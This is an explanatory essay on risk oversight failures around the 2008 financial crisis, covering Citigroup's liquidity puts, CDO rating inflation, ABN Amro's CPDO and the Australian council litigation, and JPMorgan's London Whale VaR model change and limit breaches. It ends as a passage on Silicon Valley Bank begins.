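### Citigroup and the liquidity puts

Much of Citigroup's exposure was to securities it did not own. The bank had sold some CDO securities with a "liquidity put", an option that let buyers sell them back to the bank at the original price. If a buyer paid $100 million and the market price fell to $60 million, the buyer could make Citigroup take the securities back for $100 million. Buyers would use the option only when the securities had become hard to sell at the original price, which is when Citigroup would least want them.

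Citigroup put its exposure to subprime mortgages at about $55 billion on 4 November 2007. Of this, $43 billion was in super-senior tranches, according to *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009), a Delaware judge's opinion that takes its facts from the suing shareholders' complaint. A 2010 letter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, divides the $43 billion into $16 billion that the bank held directly and $27 billion of liquidity puts and similar options. Citigroup at first expected to lose $8 billion to $11 billion in the last quarter of 2007, but by January 2008 the write-down for that quarter had reached $18.1 billion. From mid-2007 to the end of 2009, it wrote down its loans and investments by more than $130 billion, and the law review article *Citigroup* (2014) reports that the federal government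 provided $45 billion of new capital.

Staff below the top knew about the position. Barnes (2010), a former Citigroup risk manager, testified that the market risk department had set a limit on the face value of the super-seniors, which covered the liquidity puts. Citigroup therefore had a kind of control that UBS lacked, but the people who set the limit evidently thought the tranches safe enough to allow tens of billions of dollars. Maheras (2010), who had helped run the investment bank, said that in the autumn of 2007 he still believed the holdings were safe, based on what "the experts in the business" had told him.

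*Rubin says he learned late* (2010) reports that Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who sat on the board and advised the bank's management, testified that he did not recall knowing of the $43 billion before September 2007. Charles Prince, the chief executive, said he had not known about the build-up either. On 15 October the bank publicly put its subprime exposure at $13 billion, and three weeks later it announced a figure of $55 billion. The commission later asked Prince to explain the difference. The other directors must have known by 4 November, the day Prince resigned, but Rubin's testimony doesn't show when they first heard.

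Prince also testified that if someone had told him earlier about $40 billion of AAA-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention", according to HousingWire. This is an unusual admission from a former chief executive, which makes it more believable, though it also excuses him for not having asked. His comparison is misleading, because the paper was 2 percent of the bank's assets but more than a third of its shareholders' equity, which was about $120 billion at the end of 2006. Whether a leveraged bank survives a loss depends on the loss's size relative to equity, and a director could have worked out the paper's share of equity without knowing what a CDO was.

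In February 2008 the federal examiner in charge of Citigroup wrote to the bank that its risk managers had too little authority and that its board "had no effective oversight role" (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011). He was right that oversight had failed, but he wrote after the losses, and his own agency had supervised the bank while its structured credit position grew.

One warning at Citigroup fits the idea that its leaders knew. Richard Bowen, the chief underwriter in consumer lending, told the board from early 2006 that the bank was taking on large numbers of bad and fraudulent mortgages, according to Naked Capitalism's *Quelle Surprise! More Proof That the FCIC Was a Whitewash* (2013), a fiercely critical blog post. In November 2007 he wrote to Rubin and demanded an outside investigation, which confirmed that controls had broken down in 2005. If that account is accurate, somebody at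 the top was unwilling to act on a clear report. But Bowen warned about the quality of loans, not about the super-senior tranches. To connect the two, a director had to see that bad loans in many places could wipe out every layer of protection at once, which the bank's own specialists did not believe.

### A CDO that no buyer could check

In the examples so far, someone with the right data and a better assumption could have found the danger. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a CDO market in which even a buyer with the correct model and a powerful computer could not find it.

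In the paper's simplest model, a seller has many groups of loans, such as loans in New Jersey to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some groups are "lemons" whose loans always default. The seller knows which groups are lemons, but the buyer knows only roughly how many to expect. Loans in the other groups default independently half of the time, an artificially high rate that keeps the arithmetic easy. The seller packs all the loans into many CDOs, and everyone can see which loans are in each one.

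A CDO of 100 loans might pay in full unless more than 65 default. It would fail about 0.1 percent of the time with no lemons (bad loans), and about 11 percent of the time if the seller slipped in 20. An honest seller who assigned loans at random would spread the lemons thinly, leaving few CDOs in danger. A dishonest seller concentrates them in a minority of CDOs and sells these at the same price as the rest.

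The buyer can look for signs of rigging, because the rigged CDOs will draw on a particular set of groups more often than they would by chance. But the buyer doesn't know which CDOs or which groups to look at. Checking every possible set of groups would reveal the rigging, but with 1,000 groups there are more than 10<sup>139</sup> ways to choose 100 of them. A quick comparison of CDOs would catch a seller who put the same 20 bad groups into every rigged one, but a careful seller has many bad groups and picks a different handful for each CDO, so that any two rigged CDOs have little in common.

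Computer scientists call this the densest subgraph problem. The result depends on an unproven assumption that, for markets of certain shapes, no algorithm can tell a rigged market from a random one in a practical amount of time. The operations researcher Mike Trick objected that computers often solve problems that are hard in theory. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a post on the blog Healthy Algorithms, relays his objection and replies that the assumption concerns typical cases rather than worst cases, which are where theory and practice usually differ. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a better algorithm could still weaken the result.

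The damage depends on the contract. The CDO in the example pays nothing once losses pass the threshold, which makes rigging very profitable. An ordinary senior tranche loses only the excess, and the buyer's hidden loss can never exceed the value of the lemons. In a large market with 100 loans in each group, the paper's formulas put the loss at roughly 1 percent of that value if the seller is honest and 10 percent if the seller cheats, ignoring constant factors. In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove the cheating even after the defaults. But the paper also shows that, in its simple setting, derivatives can be designed to resist cheating.

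This result shows that full disclosure may not be enough, because buyers may still be unable to check a CDO's risk when its entire contents are published. A buyer can still protect itself by paying only what a rigged CDO would be worth. The result doesn't explain the losses at UBS and Citigroup, however. It concerns a buyer deceived by a better-informed seller, and these banks had put together many of the CDOs themselves. It also assumes that the buyer knows the true odds of default, which the banks did not. There is no evidence that any seller rigged CDOs in this way before 2008, although according to the paper such rigging would be hard to find.

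### What the insiders believed

Arrangers of CDOs kept the tranches they considered safest, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission takes this as a sign that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS believed their own models. This is good evidence that the banks did not plan to pass all the risk to customers, but weaker evidence of what their employees believed, because bankers earned fees and bonuses on the volume of deals, and a deal could go ahead only if somebody held the top tranche. A trader who privately expected trouble in three years could still gain from closing the deal this year with the bank's money.

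Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, avoid this problem by looking at what people did with their own money. They identified middle managers in mortgage securitization, from vice presidents to managing directors, using the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. For comparison, they did the same for stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts were useful because they worked at similar firms and probably received similar bonuses.

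House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. In Los Angeles they rose by more than 170 percent and fell by more than 40 percent. Managers who foresaw this could have sold their homes in 2004–2006. But selling a family home is costly and nobody can time a crash exactly, so the study also checked whether managers had at least avoided buying second homes or trading up to more expensive ones.

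The managers failed both tests. They increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mostly by buying second homes and more expensive ones, and their homes did significantly worse as investments than the comparison groups' homes. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Managers did particularly poorly at firms that sold the securities and at firms whose shares later performed badly. Bonuses alone don't seem to explain the purchases, because the managers were no more cautious relative to their incomes than the comparison groups, though the income data are noisy.

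Cheng and colleagues point out limits to their study. They could not see whether a manager had offset the risk elsewhere, for instance by betting against housing shares. People also buy homes to live in and to show off. And the managers were not subprime borrowers themselves, so their purchases reflect their views on house prices in general rather than on subprime housing. A manager could have known that the loans in a pool were bad and still have bought a beach house if he thought rising prices would save the borrowers from default. E-mails from later lawsuits, in which people who issued CDOs called mortgage securities garbage, are consistent with this.

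The claim that insiders "knew and sold anyway" is partly true of the loans but mostly false of the crash. Some insiders knew that lending standards had collapsed, and those who kept selling without disclosing it cannot use the models as an excuse. Far fewer seem to have expected house prices to fall nationally or the super-senior tranches to lose money.

Some people did better with much the same information, so "they could not know" is also too strong. In a preliminary version of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. Some of UBS's competitors began to cut their securitization business and their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, about a year before UBS understood its position. Some may have been lucky, and cautious firms are easy to pick out afterwards. But they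 could decide that they had enough American mortgages without pricing every tranche correctly.

The insurer American International Group (AIG), which had guaranteed many super-senior tranches, acted on this judgment but did not save itself. In the spring of 2006 it began to cut back on insuring subprime CDOs, but banks kept making them and held more of the risk themselves. Gary Gorton, the finance professor who had designed AIG's model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this had seemed "kind of odd", given what AIG had concluded. But AIG kept the guarantees it had already sold. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who was involved with the unit that sold them, told investors that he could not see a realistic scenario in which the company would lose a single dollar on them. The federal government rescued AIG in September 2008.

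## Credit ratings in place of the buyer's own judgment

At UBS and Citigroup, people stopped asking about a security once they knew it was rated AAA. This is outsourced judgment, which means adopting someone else's conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. An overseer who takes advice hears the reasons and weighs them. Suppose an adviser tells pension trustees that a bond is safe because the borrower earns four times its interest bill. The trustees can ask what would happen if earnings halved, or decide that four times is too little. Trustees who buy the same bond because it is rated AAA have no reasoning to question, and if the borrower's earnings fall, they may find out only when the agency changes the rating.

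Outsourcing credit analysis is often sensible, because it would be wasteful for a thousand small investors to analyse the same bond, and the agencies had a long record of rating ordinary companies. But a rating covers only the risk that a security will not pay what it promised. It does not measure how far the price might fall in the meantime, or whether anybody would buy the security in a panic. When an agency makes a mistake, all the buyers who relied on it are wrong at the same time.

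### How a tranche got its rating

To rate a CDO tranche, an agency first set the failure rate it would tolerate. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) gives the example of an AAA tranche of a CDO with a seven-year life, for which Fitch allowed 0.08 percent. The agency simulated the pool thousands of times to find the loss that the pool would exceed in only 0.08 percent of runs. The bank arranging the deal separately calculated the largest loss at which the tranche would still pay in full and on time. If the first figure was 30 percent and the second was 30.72 percent, the tranche passed. Griffin and Tang also report that the agencies gave away their software, so a bank could test its tranches beforehand and adjust them until they passed. If the bank still disagreed with an agency, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another.

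The bank also paid for the rating. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription, but in 1970 the agencies switched to charging the issuer, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

Regulators also relied on ratings in place of their own judgment. Under US rules from 2001, a bank generally needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA tranches made from such loans. Other rules barred some institutions from buying anything below a certain grade. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls the power this gave the agencies a "regulatory license". On his account, issuers pay for access to regulated buyers, and would do so even if the rating contained no useful information. An agency can therefore keep its customers after a run of bad ratings, because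 the buyers still need ratings to satisfy the rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that such rules had put pressure on agencies to inflate ratings.

### Evidence that agencies inflated CDO ratings

After more than 150 interviews and depositions, the subcommittee's staff blamed the inaccurate ratings on a system in which issuers paid for them, the agencies' pursuit of market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models and a shortage of staff. Agencies later cut more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade. The report describes the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 as perhaps the immediate trigger of the crisis.

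Internal documents can show that some analysts had doubts, but not how often those doubts affected a rating. Griffin and Tang could measure this more directly, using one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, about 63 percent of a deal qualified for AAA under the agency's model, but 75.5 percent received that rating. The agency adjusted the AAA share upward in 84 percent of cases.

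The agency made its largest adjustments where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6 percent, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing. As a result, very different pools had AAA tranches of similar size.

The agencies had always said that a committee, not a model, decides a rating, and that it considers factors such as the manager's experience and any insurance. But these factors did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more. Griffin and Tang could not see everything the committees saw, and they studied only one agency. Still, if the committees had been adding good judgment to a crude model, the deals they favoured should have done better.

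The agency also departed from its own standard for AAA. Until April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded in the published version of the study that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

Two follow-up studies suggest that incentives influenced ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that the department of an agency that rated new deals made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies adjusted ratings upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted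 more often than those rated by only one of them. A board that demands two ratings may therefore get less protection than it expects.

### Why AAA mortgage securities survived and AAA CDOs did not

AAA mortgage securities lost much less than their downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* that American mortgage securities rated AAA and without a government-backed guarantee had lost 2.3 percent on average by the end of 2013. The subprime ones among them had lost only 0.42 percent, though even this is large for AAA, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), a post on a statistics blog. Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA securities "modest" and dispute that improper ratings of mortgage securities were a major cause of the crisis.

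This finding is strong evidence against the claim that subprime AAA ratings were worthless. It is less reassuring for an investor who had to sell in 2008, when prices were far below what the securities eventually paid. It also covers only securities backed directly by mortgages, not the CDOs that banks made from them.

The CDOs did much worse because they consisted largely of thin lower tranches. If every pool of mortgages loses 10 percent, an AAA tranche that is safe until losses reach 20 percent loses nothing. A BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 4 and 5 percent loses everything, and so does a CDO made entirely of such tranches, including its AAA slice.

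By July 2009, agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of the AAA tranches in Griffin and Tang's sample that came from CDOs of asset-backed securities (mostly mortgage securities), compared with 30 percent of those from CDOs of corporate loans. A buyer who looked only at the rating could not have told the two groups apart.

### A debt that raised its bets after losing

The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) was a ten-year investment that the Dutch bank ABN Amro invented in 2006. Australian councils sued over their losses, and Justice Jayne Jagot, who heard the case, accepted a description of the CPDO as "grotesquely complicated". This account follows the Federal Court of Australia's own summary of its judgment in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012).

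A CPDO earned money by selling credit default swaps, contracts that resemble insurance against a company's default. The companies belonged to two large indices, CDX and iTraxx. The yearly premium on a swap is called the spread, and it rises when investors think defaults are more likely. A seller who agreed to a lower spread then has a loss, because the same protection now costs more. Every six months the CPDO closed its contracts and opened new ones at the current spread.

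A council's A$1 million investment could back A$15 million of these contracts. At a spread of 0.32 percent, they brought in A$48,000 a year before fees. If rising spreads cut the value of the contracts by 2 percent, the council lost A$300,000 on paper. The next contracts would pay a higher premium, though, and the CPDO would recover if spreads fell back to normal. The strategy depended on spreads doing so. If they kept rising and total losses reached 6 percent of the A$15 million, only A$100,000 of the council's money was left. Below that level, the CPDO stopped trading and paid out whatever remained.

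After a loss, a formula increased the contracts to win the money back, up to a cap of 15 times the original investment. ABN Amro compared this to doubling your bets in a casino, where most of the time you can "bet yourself out of the hole". A gambler with $63 who bets $1 on a fair coin and doubles the bet after each loss until he wins will gain $1 unless he loses six times in a row, which happens once in 64 attempts and costs him all $63. Frequent small gains with a rare large loss do well under a rating that measures how often an investment fails but ignores how much it loses.

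The councils' CPDOs, called Rembrandt notes, started at the cap and stayed there, so the number of contracts neither rose after losses nor shrank with the investment. When the notes had fallen to 40 percent of their original value, each remaining dollar supported A$37.50 of contracts.

### How the Rembrandt notes got AAA

S&P tested a CPDO by simulating its performance, typically in 100,000 possible futures. To get a AAA rating, it had to fail in fewer than 0.728 percent of them, or 728 in 100,000. ABN Amro had hired two former S&P employees and had a good idea of how the agency would calculate the rating. It worked out a set of inputs that would pass, then pressed S&P to use them.

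| Input | Market evidence | ABN Amro's proposal | S&P's main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of spreads | 28–29% | 25% | 15% |
| Long-run average spread | About 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% for one year, then 0.8% for nine |
| Starting spread | 0.36% at first, 0.29% when S&P rated the councils' notes | 0.36% | 0.36% |

ABN Amro supplied the 15 percent volatility figure and stated in five written messages that it was the historical average. The figure was wrong, and S&P could easily have checked it but did not. With the correct figure, the CPDO could not have passed. S&P had used 35 percent for another product based on the same indices.

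In the model, a CPDO did better when the long-run spread was higher, although high spreads are a sign of danger. This may be because the model raised the premiums without also raising the number of defaults. S&P's committee thought ABN Amro's figure of 1.0 percent for the long-run spread was too high, and settled on one year at 0.4 percent followed by nine at 0.8 percent. Two years at 0.4 percent would have failed the test. Justice Jagot found no rational basis for choosing one year over two except that it produced the desired rating.

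By mid-October 2006, S&P had recognised that its volatility figure was too low and that spreads had fallen too far for a standard CPDO to get AAA. It still gave the councils' notes AAA on 31 October. It ran no model on them because it treated them as a copy of an earlier deal. A senior analyst who had worked on the CPDO ratings wrote that "they had nothing to do with the model". The problem had begun as a model error, but by then it was closer to an unwillingness to correct the error, since people at S&P knew the inputs were wrong.

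### What the courts held

The councils bought the notes from Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm their own associations had set up and later sold. LGFS had been losing deposits to sellers of CDOs and wanted a high-yielding product of its own. It bought A$45 million of the notes and sold about A$16 million to 13 councils that later sued. By the time S&P cut the rating to BBB+ in February 2008, the notes had lost more than 60 percent of their value. LGFS's investment policy did not allow it to keep them at that rating, so it sold the rest to its parent company and lost nearly A$16 million. The councils kept their notes until October 2008 and got back less than 10 percent of their money.

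In November 2012, Justice Jagot held that S&P had been negligent and had misled investors, because an AAA rating implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for it. She also found that ABN Amro had engaged in misleading conduct, and that LGFS had misled the councils and breached its duty to put their interests first. She divided liability for the councils' losses equally among the three firms and rejected arguments that the councils' own carelessness had contributed to those losses. The judgment was believed to be the first of its kind against a rating agency, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015).

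S&P accepted on appeal that the rating was flawed, but argued that it owed no duty of care to investors it had never met. Three judges rejected this argument in June 2014. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that S&P knew buyers of the notes would rely on its opinion, which none of the councils could replicate or "second-guess". The court dismissed all the appeals, though Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* notes that it allowed one cross-appeal about how to divide the liability.

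In *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, the lawyers Clarke and Edwards (2014) object that the ruling may reward investors who never try to assess a risk. They think a buyer who cannot assess a product should pay an adviser who can, or buy something else. Buying something else is sound advice, since a council that refused what it could not explain would have kept its money. Paying an adviser would not necessarily have helped. The councils believed that LGFS was acting in their interests, and two had formal advice contracts with it, but LGFS relied on the same rating and had a reason to sell. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* reports the court's remark that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

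LGFS did not tell the councils how sharply the notes' value could change, and the councils lacked the skill to reproduce the rating even with the inputs. But S&P could have checked the risk just by calculating a volatility from market data.

### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

In 2010, Congress tried to end the regulatory license through Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis. The section required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness. Under a 2012 rule, a national bank that buys a security as investment grade cannot rely on ratings alone and must itself determine that the issuer has adequate capacity to pay.

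Bank regulators replaced ratings with formulas for the capital a bank must hold against a tranche. The main formula uses the level of losses at which the tranche starts to lose money, the level at which it is worthless, and the share of loans in the pool that are in serious trouble. A formula is also somebody else's conclusion, but a director can look up how it works, and the bank selling the tranche cannot negotiate the result. A bank that cannot show its supervisor a comprehensive understanding of a tranche must give it a risk weight of 1,250 percent, which at a capital requirement of 8 percent means holding a dollar of capital for every dollar invested (12.5 × 0.08 = 1).

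Section 939A applies to federal agencies, but states regulate US insurers. The state regulators' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still uses agency ratings to set the capital that insurers need for many of their bonds. Insurers have meanwhile bought large amounts of private credit, or loans made outside the banks and the public bond market. Many of these loans have a private rating, which the rating agency shows only to the borrower and the investors.

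In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that life insurers' growing use of private ratings from smaller agencies could inflate assessments of credit quality. The NAIC's analysts had compared private ratings with their own assessments and usually found the private ratings higher, in some cases by several steps. Since January 2026 the analysts have been able to challenge a rating that seems at least three steps too high.

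A gap between two opinions does not prove that the agency's is wrong, and many of these loans have yet to go through a long recession. Private ratings are also harder to test than ratings on CDOs were. Potential buyers of the first CPDOs could read about the AAA rating and ask ABN Amro awkward questions about it, and several did. When an insurer's board relies on a private rating, far fewer outsiders can notice a mistake.

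## Risk limits and model changes in the London Whale loss

ABN Amro got its AAA rating by pressing for inputs that would pass the agency's test. Traders inside a bank can do something similar if the limit on their trading depends on a model. A risk limit is a ceiling that staff may not exceed without permission from someone more senior. Some limits apply to positions, such as "no more than $10 billion of contracts on this index", and an auditor can check them by adding up the trades. Others apply to a figure that a model calculates from the positions, such as a value at risk (VaR) of $95 million. A trader who reaches a VaR limit can sell something, ask for a higher limit, or get the model changed so that the same trades produce a lower figure.

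Limits on positions are crude. Contracts worth $10 billion that expire next month are usually less risky than contracts of the same value that last ten years, and a bank that has bought and sold the same contract may have a huge total position but almost no risk. Models can account for these differences, so a careful bank uses both position limits and limits on modelled risk.

### A hedge that grew to $157 billion

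JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. In 2006 it also began trading credit derivatives, mainly default swaps, the insurance-like contracts that CPDOs sold. The fullest account of what followed is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The investigators had nearly 90,000 documents and many recorded calls, but four key employees in London refused to speak to them.

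The bank called the portfolio a hedge, meaning that it should gain value when the bank's other assets lost money in a credit crisis. But the bank could not produce documents showing which assets the portfolio protected or how its size was chosen. During 2011 the portfolio's net notional value grew from $4 billion to $51 billion.

In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The simplest way was to close some contracts, but the traders kept the protection they had bought against defaults and offset it by selling protection on other contracts, which also brought in premiums. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion and the office had, on balance, sold more protection than it had bought, so the portfolio would lose money in the kind of crisis it was supposed to insure against. Hedge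 funds puzzled by the price movements began to talk about a "London Whale", who turned out to be JPMorgan trader Bruno Iksil.

### An old limit on a new model

JPMorgan used a 95 percent VaR, a loss it expected to exceed on 12 or 13 days a year. The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office's VaR and the bank's over their limits for four days.

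The bank's written policy required a business in breach to reduce its positions immediately unless it got an exemption. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. According to the e-mail asking for their approval, a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44 percent. Dimon told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

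The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. The new model put the VaR for 27 January at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. Somebody had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million when the model changed, but the bank left it at $95 million. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained that "everything can't happen at once". Because the new model halved the figure for the same trades, a limit equivalent to the old $95 million would have been $47.5 million, which is lower than even the recommended $70 million.

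The new model left the traders plenty of room under the VaR limit. One of the office's risk officers said that under the old model, each additional $1 billion in a particular index added about $1 million to VaR. If the increase was half as large under the new model, the traders could add another $58 billion before using up the remaining $29 million. On 6 April, VaR was $68 million under the new model, well within the limit. Under the old model it would have been $192 million, about twice the limit.

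### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who had never designed a VaR model, built the new one under pressure from Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders. Hagan also ran it, typing data into several spreadsheets every trading day. The bank's model reviewers called this process "error prone" and asked the office to automate it, but they approved the model without waiting, and the office never automated the process. The reviewers also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, although the bank normally ran two models side by side for several months.

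Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes the result as a very common problem, an error in a spreadsheet formula. The spreadsheet measured changes in default rates and correlations. Hagan meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the formula divided it by their sum. For a move from 100 to 110, the two calculations are:

Intended: (110 − 100) ÷ 105 = 9.5%

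Actual: (110 − 100) ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change it affected. A volatility calculated from those changes would be half its proper size, and so would a simple VaR based on it. JPMorgan's model had other inputs and faults, so it is unclear how much of the fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million this error caused. Hagan said his model generally gave results about 20 percent lower than the old one, and he was surprised when the investigators told him of the 50 percent drop.

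Anyone who recalculated one row by hand could have found the error. But the traders and risk officers had predicted a much lower figure, so nobody questioned it when it appeared. The bank went back to the old model on 10 May.

### Five limits and more than 330 breaches

The office used four kinds of limit besides VaR, and the portfolio broke all of them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches between January and April 2012.

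| Limit on | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 16 January | Raised the limit, then changed the model |
| Loss if every credit spread widens by 0.01 percentage points | January; more than 1,000% over by mid-April | Planned to replace the measure |
| Loss if spreads widen by a tenth | 22 March | Stopped trading the next day but kept the positions |
| Actual losses over one, five or twenty days | Five-day limit on 26 March | No serious investigation |
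| Losses in imagined crises | 29 March | Let the breach continue through April |

Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, reasonably objected to the 0.01-point measure. It assumes that all spreads move by the same amount, but spreads on risky companies usually move more. Suppose the traders buy protection on $10 billion of risky companies' debt and sell it on $50 billion of safer companies' debt. Each 0.01-point move changes the value of five-year protection by about $500,000 per $1 billion. If every spread rises by 0.01 points, the portfolio loses about $20 million. If the risky companies' spreads rise five times as much as the safer companies' spreads, the gain on the protection bought cancels the loss on the protection sold.

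That was a good argument for adjusting the measure, as JPMorgan's Investment Bank had already done. Instead, the office kept breaching the old limit. It did not introduce more detailed limits until 1 May, and the portfolio would have breached those too if they had applied earlier.

In February a separate stress measure estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A risk manager in the office called the result "garbage". The final loss was at least $6.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, because the measure estimated losses in badly stressed markets, and credit markets in 2012 were relatively calm. Still, a result that large was a good reason to examine the positions.

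The bank's limits on actual losses should have been harder to dispute. But the bank left out of its five-day totals any day that had already broken the one-day limit, to avoid penalising a business twice. With both limits at $70 million, a desk that lost $80 million on each of two days and $20 million on each of the next three would have lost $220 million, but the five-day report would have shown a $60 million loss and no breach.

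The office had no limit on the size of its position in any one index, though the Investment Bank had such limits. By April the office had a net position of about $82 billion in a single index, equal to 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index. Hogan said that limits like the Investment Bank's would have prevented this, but they would have had to be low enough. Citigroup had a face-value limit on its super-senior tranches and still built up $43 billion of exposure.

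### Losses the traders did not report

Loss limits also depend on someone reporting the losses. Dealers quote a price to buy a credit derivative and a higher price to sell it, and the office usually valued its contracts near the midpoint. From late January, the traders began choosing more favourable prices within that range. Julien Grout, a junior trader, tracked the difference from the midpoint values in a spreadsheet. By 16 March, the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices they would have been $593 million. Iksil told Grout in a recorded call, "I can't keep this going".

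People outside the office could see that something was wrong with its valuations, because the Investment Bank valued identical contracts differently and counterparties disputed up to $690 million of collateral. In May JPMorgan's controller nevertheless found the valuations "consistent with industry practices". The bank reversed this finding after listening to the traders' calls, and in July it added $660 million to its first-quarter losses. The portfolio's reported losses rose from $2 billion in May to $4.4 billion at the end of June and reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

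### What the board and the regulator knew

The board's risk committee met on 20 March, by which time the portfolio had nearly tripled in size and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Drew, Hogan and two other senior risk officers attended, but nobody told the directors about the trading strategy, the losses or the breaches. Hogan said that he too had not known the portfolio's size until newspapers reported on it on 6 April, although he had approved the higher limit in January.

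Dimon knew about the January breach and the expected effect of the new model, but there is no sign that he asked what the traders were buying. On 11 April he received a presentation that showed the $82 billion position. Two days later, on a call with investors, he dismissed the press reports as a "tempest in a teapot", a remark he withdrew in May. Drew had stopped the trading on 23 March, so it was too late to prevent the purchases, but Dimon could still have given investors a more accurate account.

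JPMorgan did not tell its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), about the portfolio's growth in 2011. In late January 2012 the investment office told the OCC it planned to shrink the portfolio, and over the next two months the bank left important data out of its regular reports. But the OCC received the breach notices on time and knew in advance that the new model would cut VaR by 44 percent. The investigators found no evidence that OCC staff analysed the notices or asked about them. The OCC asked questions after the newspaper reports, but it accepted the bank's reassurances and considered the matter closed by the end of April.

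Nobody followed up on the notices the OCC received, so more disclosure would not have helped. The OCC needed an examiner whose job was to ask about every large breach and every model change that sharply reduced measured risk.

The OCC issued a cease-and-desist order against JPMorgan in January 2013, and the bank later paid fines commonly reported at a little over $1 billion. The bank also gave the investment office 260 limits and required staff to report large or lasting breaches to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The subcommittee doubted this would be enough, since Dimon had already heard about the breach in January 2012. It recommended that someone independent investigate each breach and that the business reduce the position within days, without raising the limit.

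### A more accurate model, or a way around the limit?

JPMorgan told the investigators that it had not changed the model to give the traders more room. Its internal task force reported that Hagan, Martin-Artajo and the office's risk staff all believed the old model overstated risk. They had some evidence, since Hagan said that losses had not exceeded the VaR once in the previous year. If the old model was accurate and each day was independent, this had about a three in a million chance of happening (0.95<sup>250</sup>). But the task force accepted that pressure from the office may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the new model's operational flaws.

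The Senate subcommittee described the VaR model change as manipulation. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo had sent Drew a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, including $7 billion by changing models. An OCC model expert told the investigators it was "no coincidence" that the new VaR model took effect while the traders were increasing their purchases.

Both accounts may be partly right, because a trader can sincerely think a model is too strict and also want permission to trade more. The bank could argue that it had agreed to $95 million of risk, so a more accurate model properly allowed a larger portfolio. That argument fails if nobody has checked whether the new model is more accurate. The clean record in 2011 was also weak evidence for 2012, when the office held so much of one index that it could not sell quickly without moving the price.

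Banks often have good reasons to change models. Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reproduces a 2013 news report that the bank had used at least four VaR formulas for this portfolio since January 2012, and that the latest change had little effect. A board can follow such changes without understanding the mathematics if it sees the old and new models' figures for the same positions side by side, and if staff reset the limit whenever they change the model.

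### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) explains that the bank had grown quickly, relied on a narrow group of customers with uninsured deposits, and put much of their money into long-term securities when interest rates were low. Those securities lost value when rates rose.

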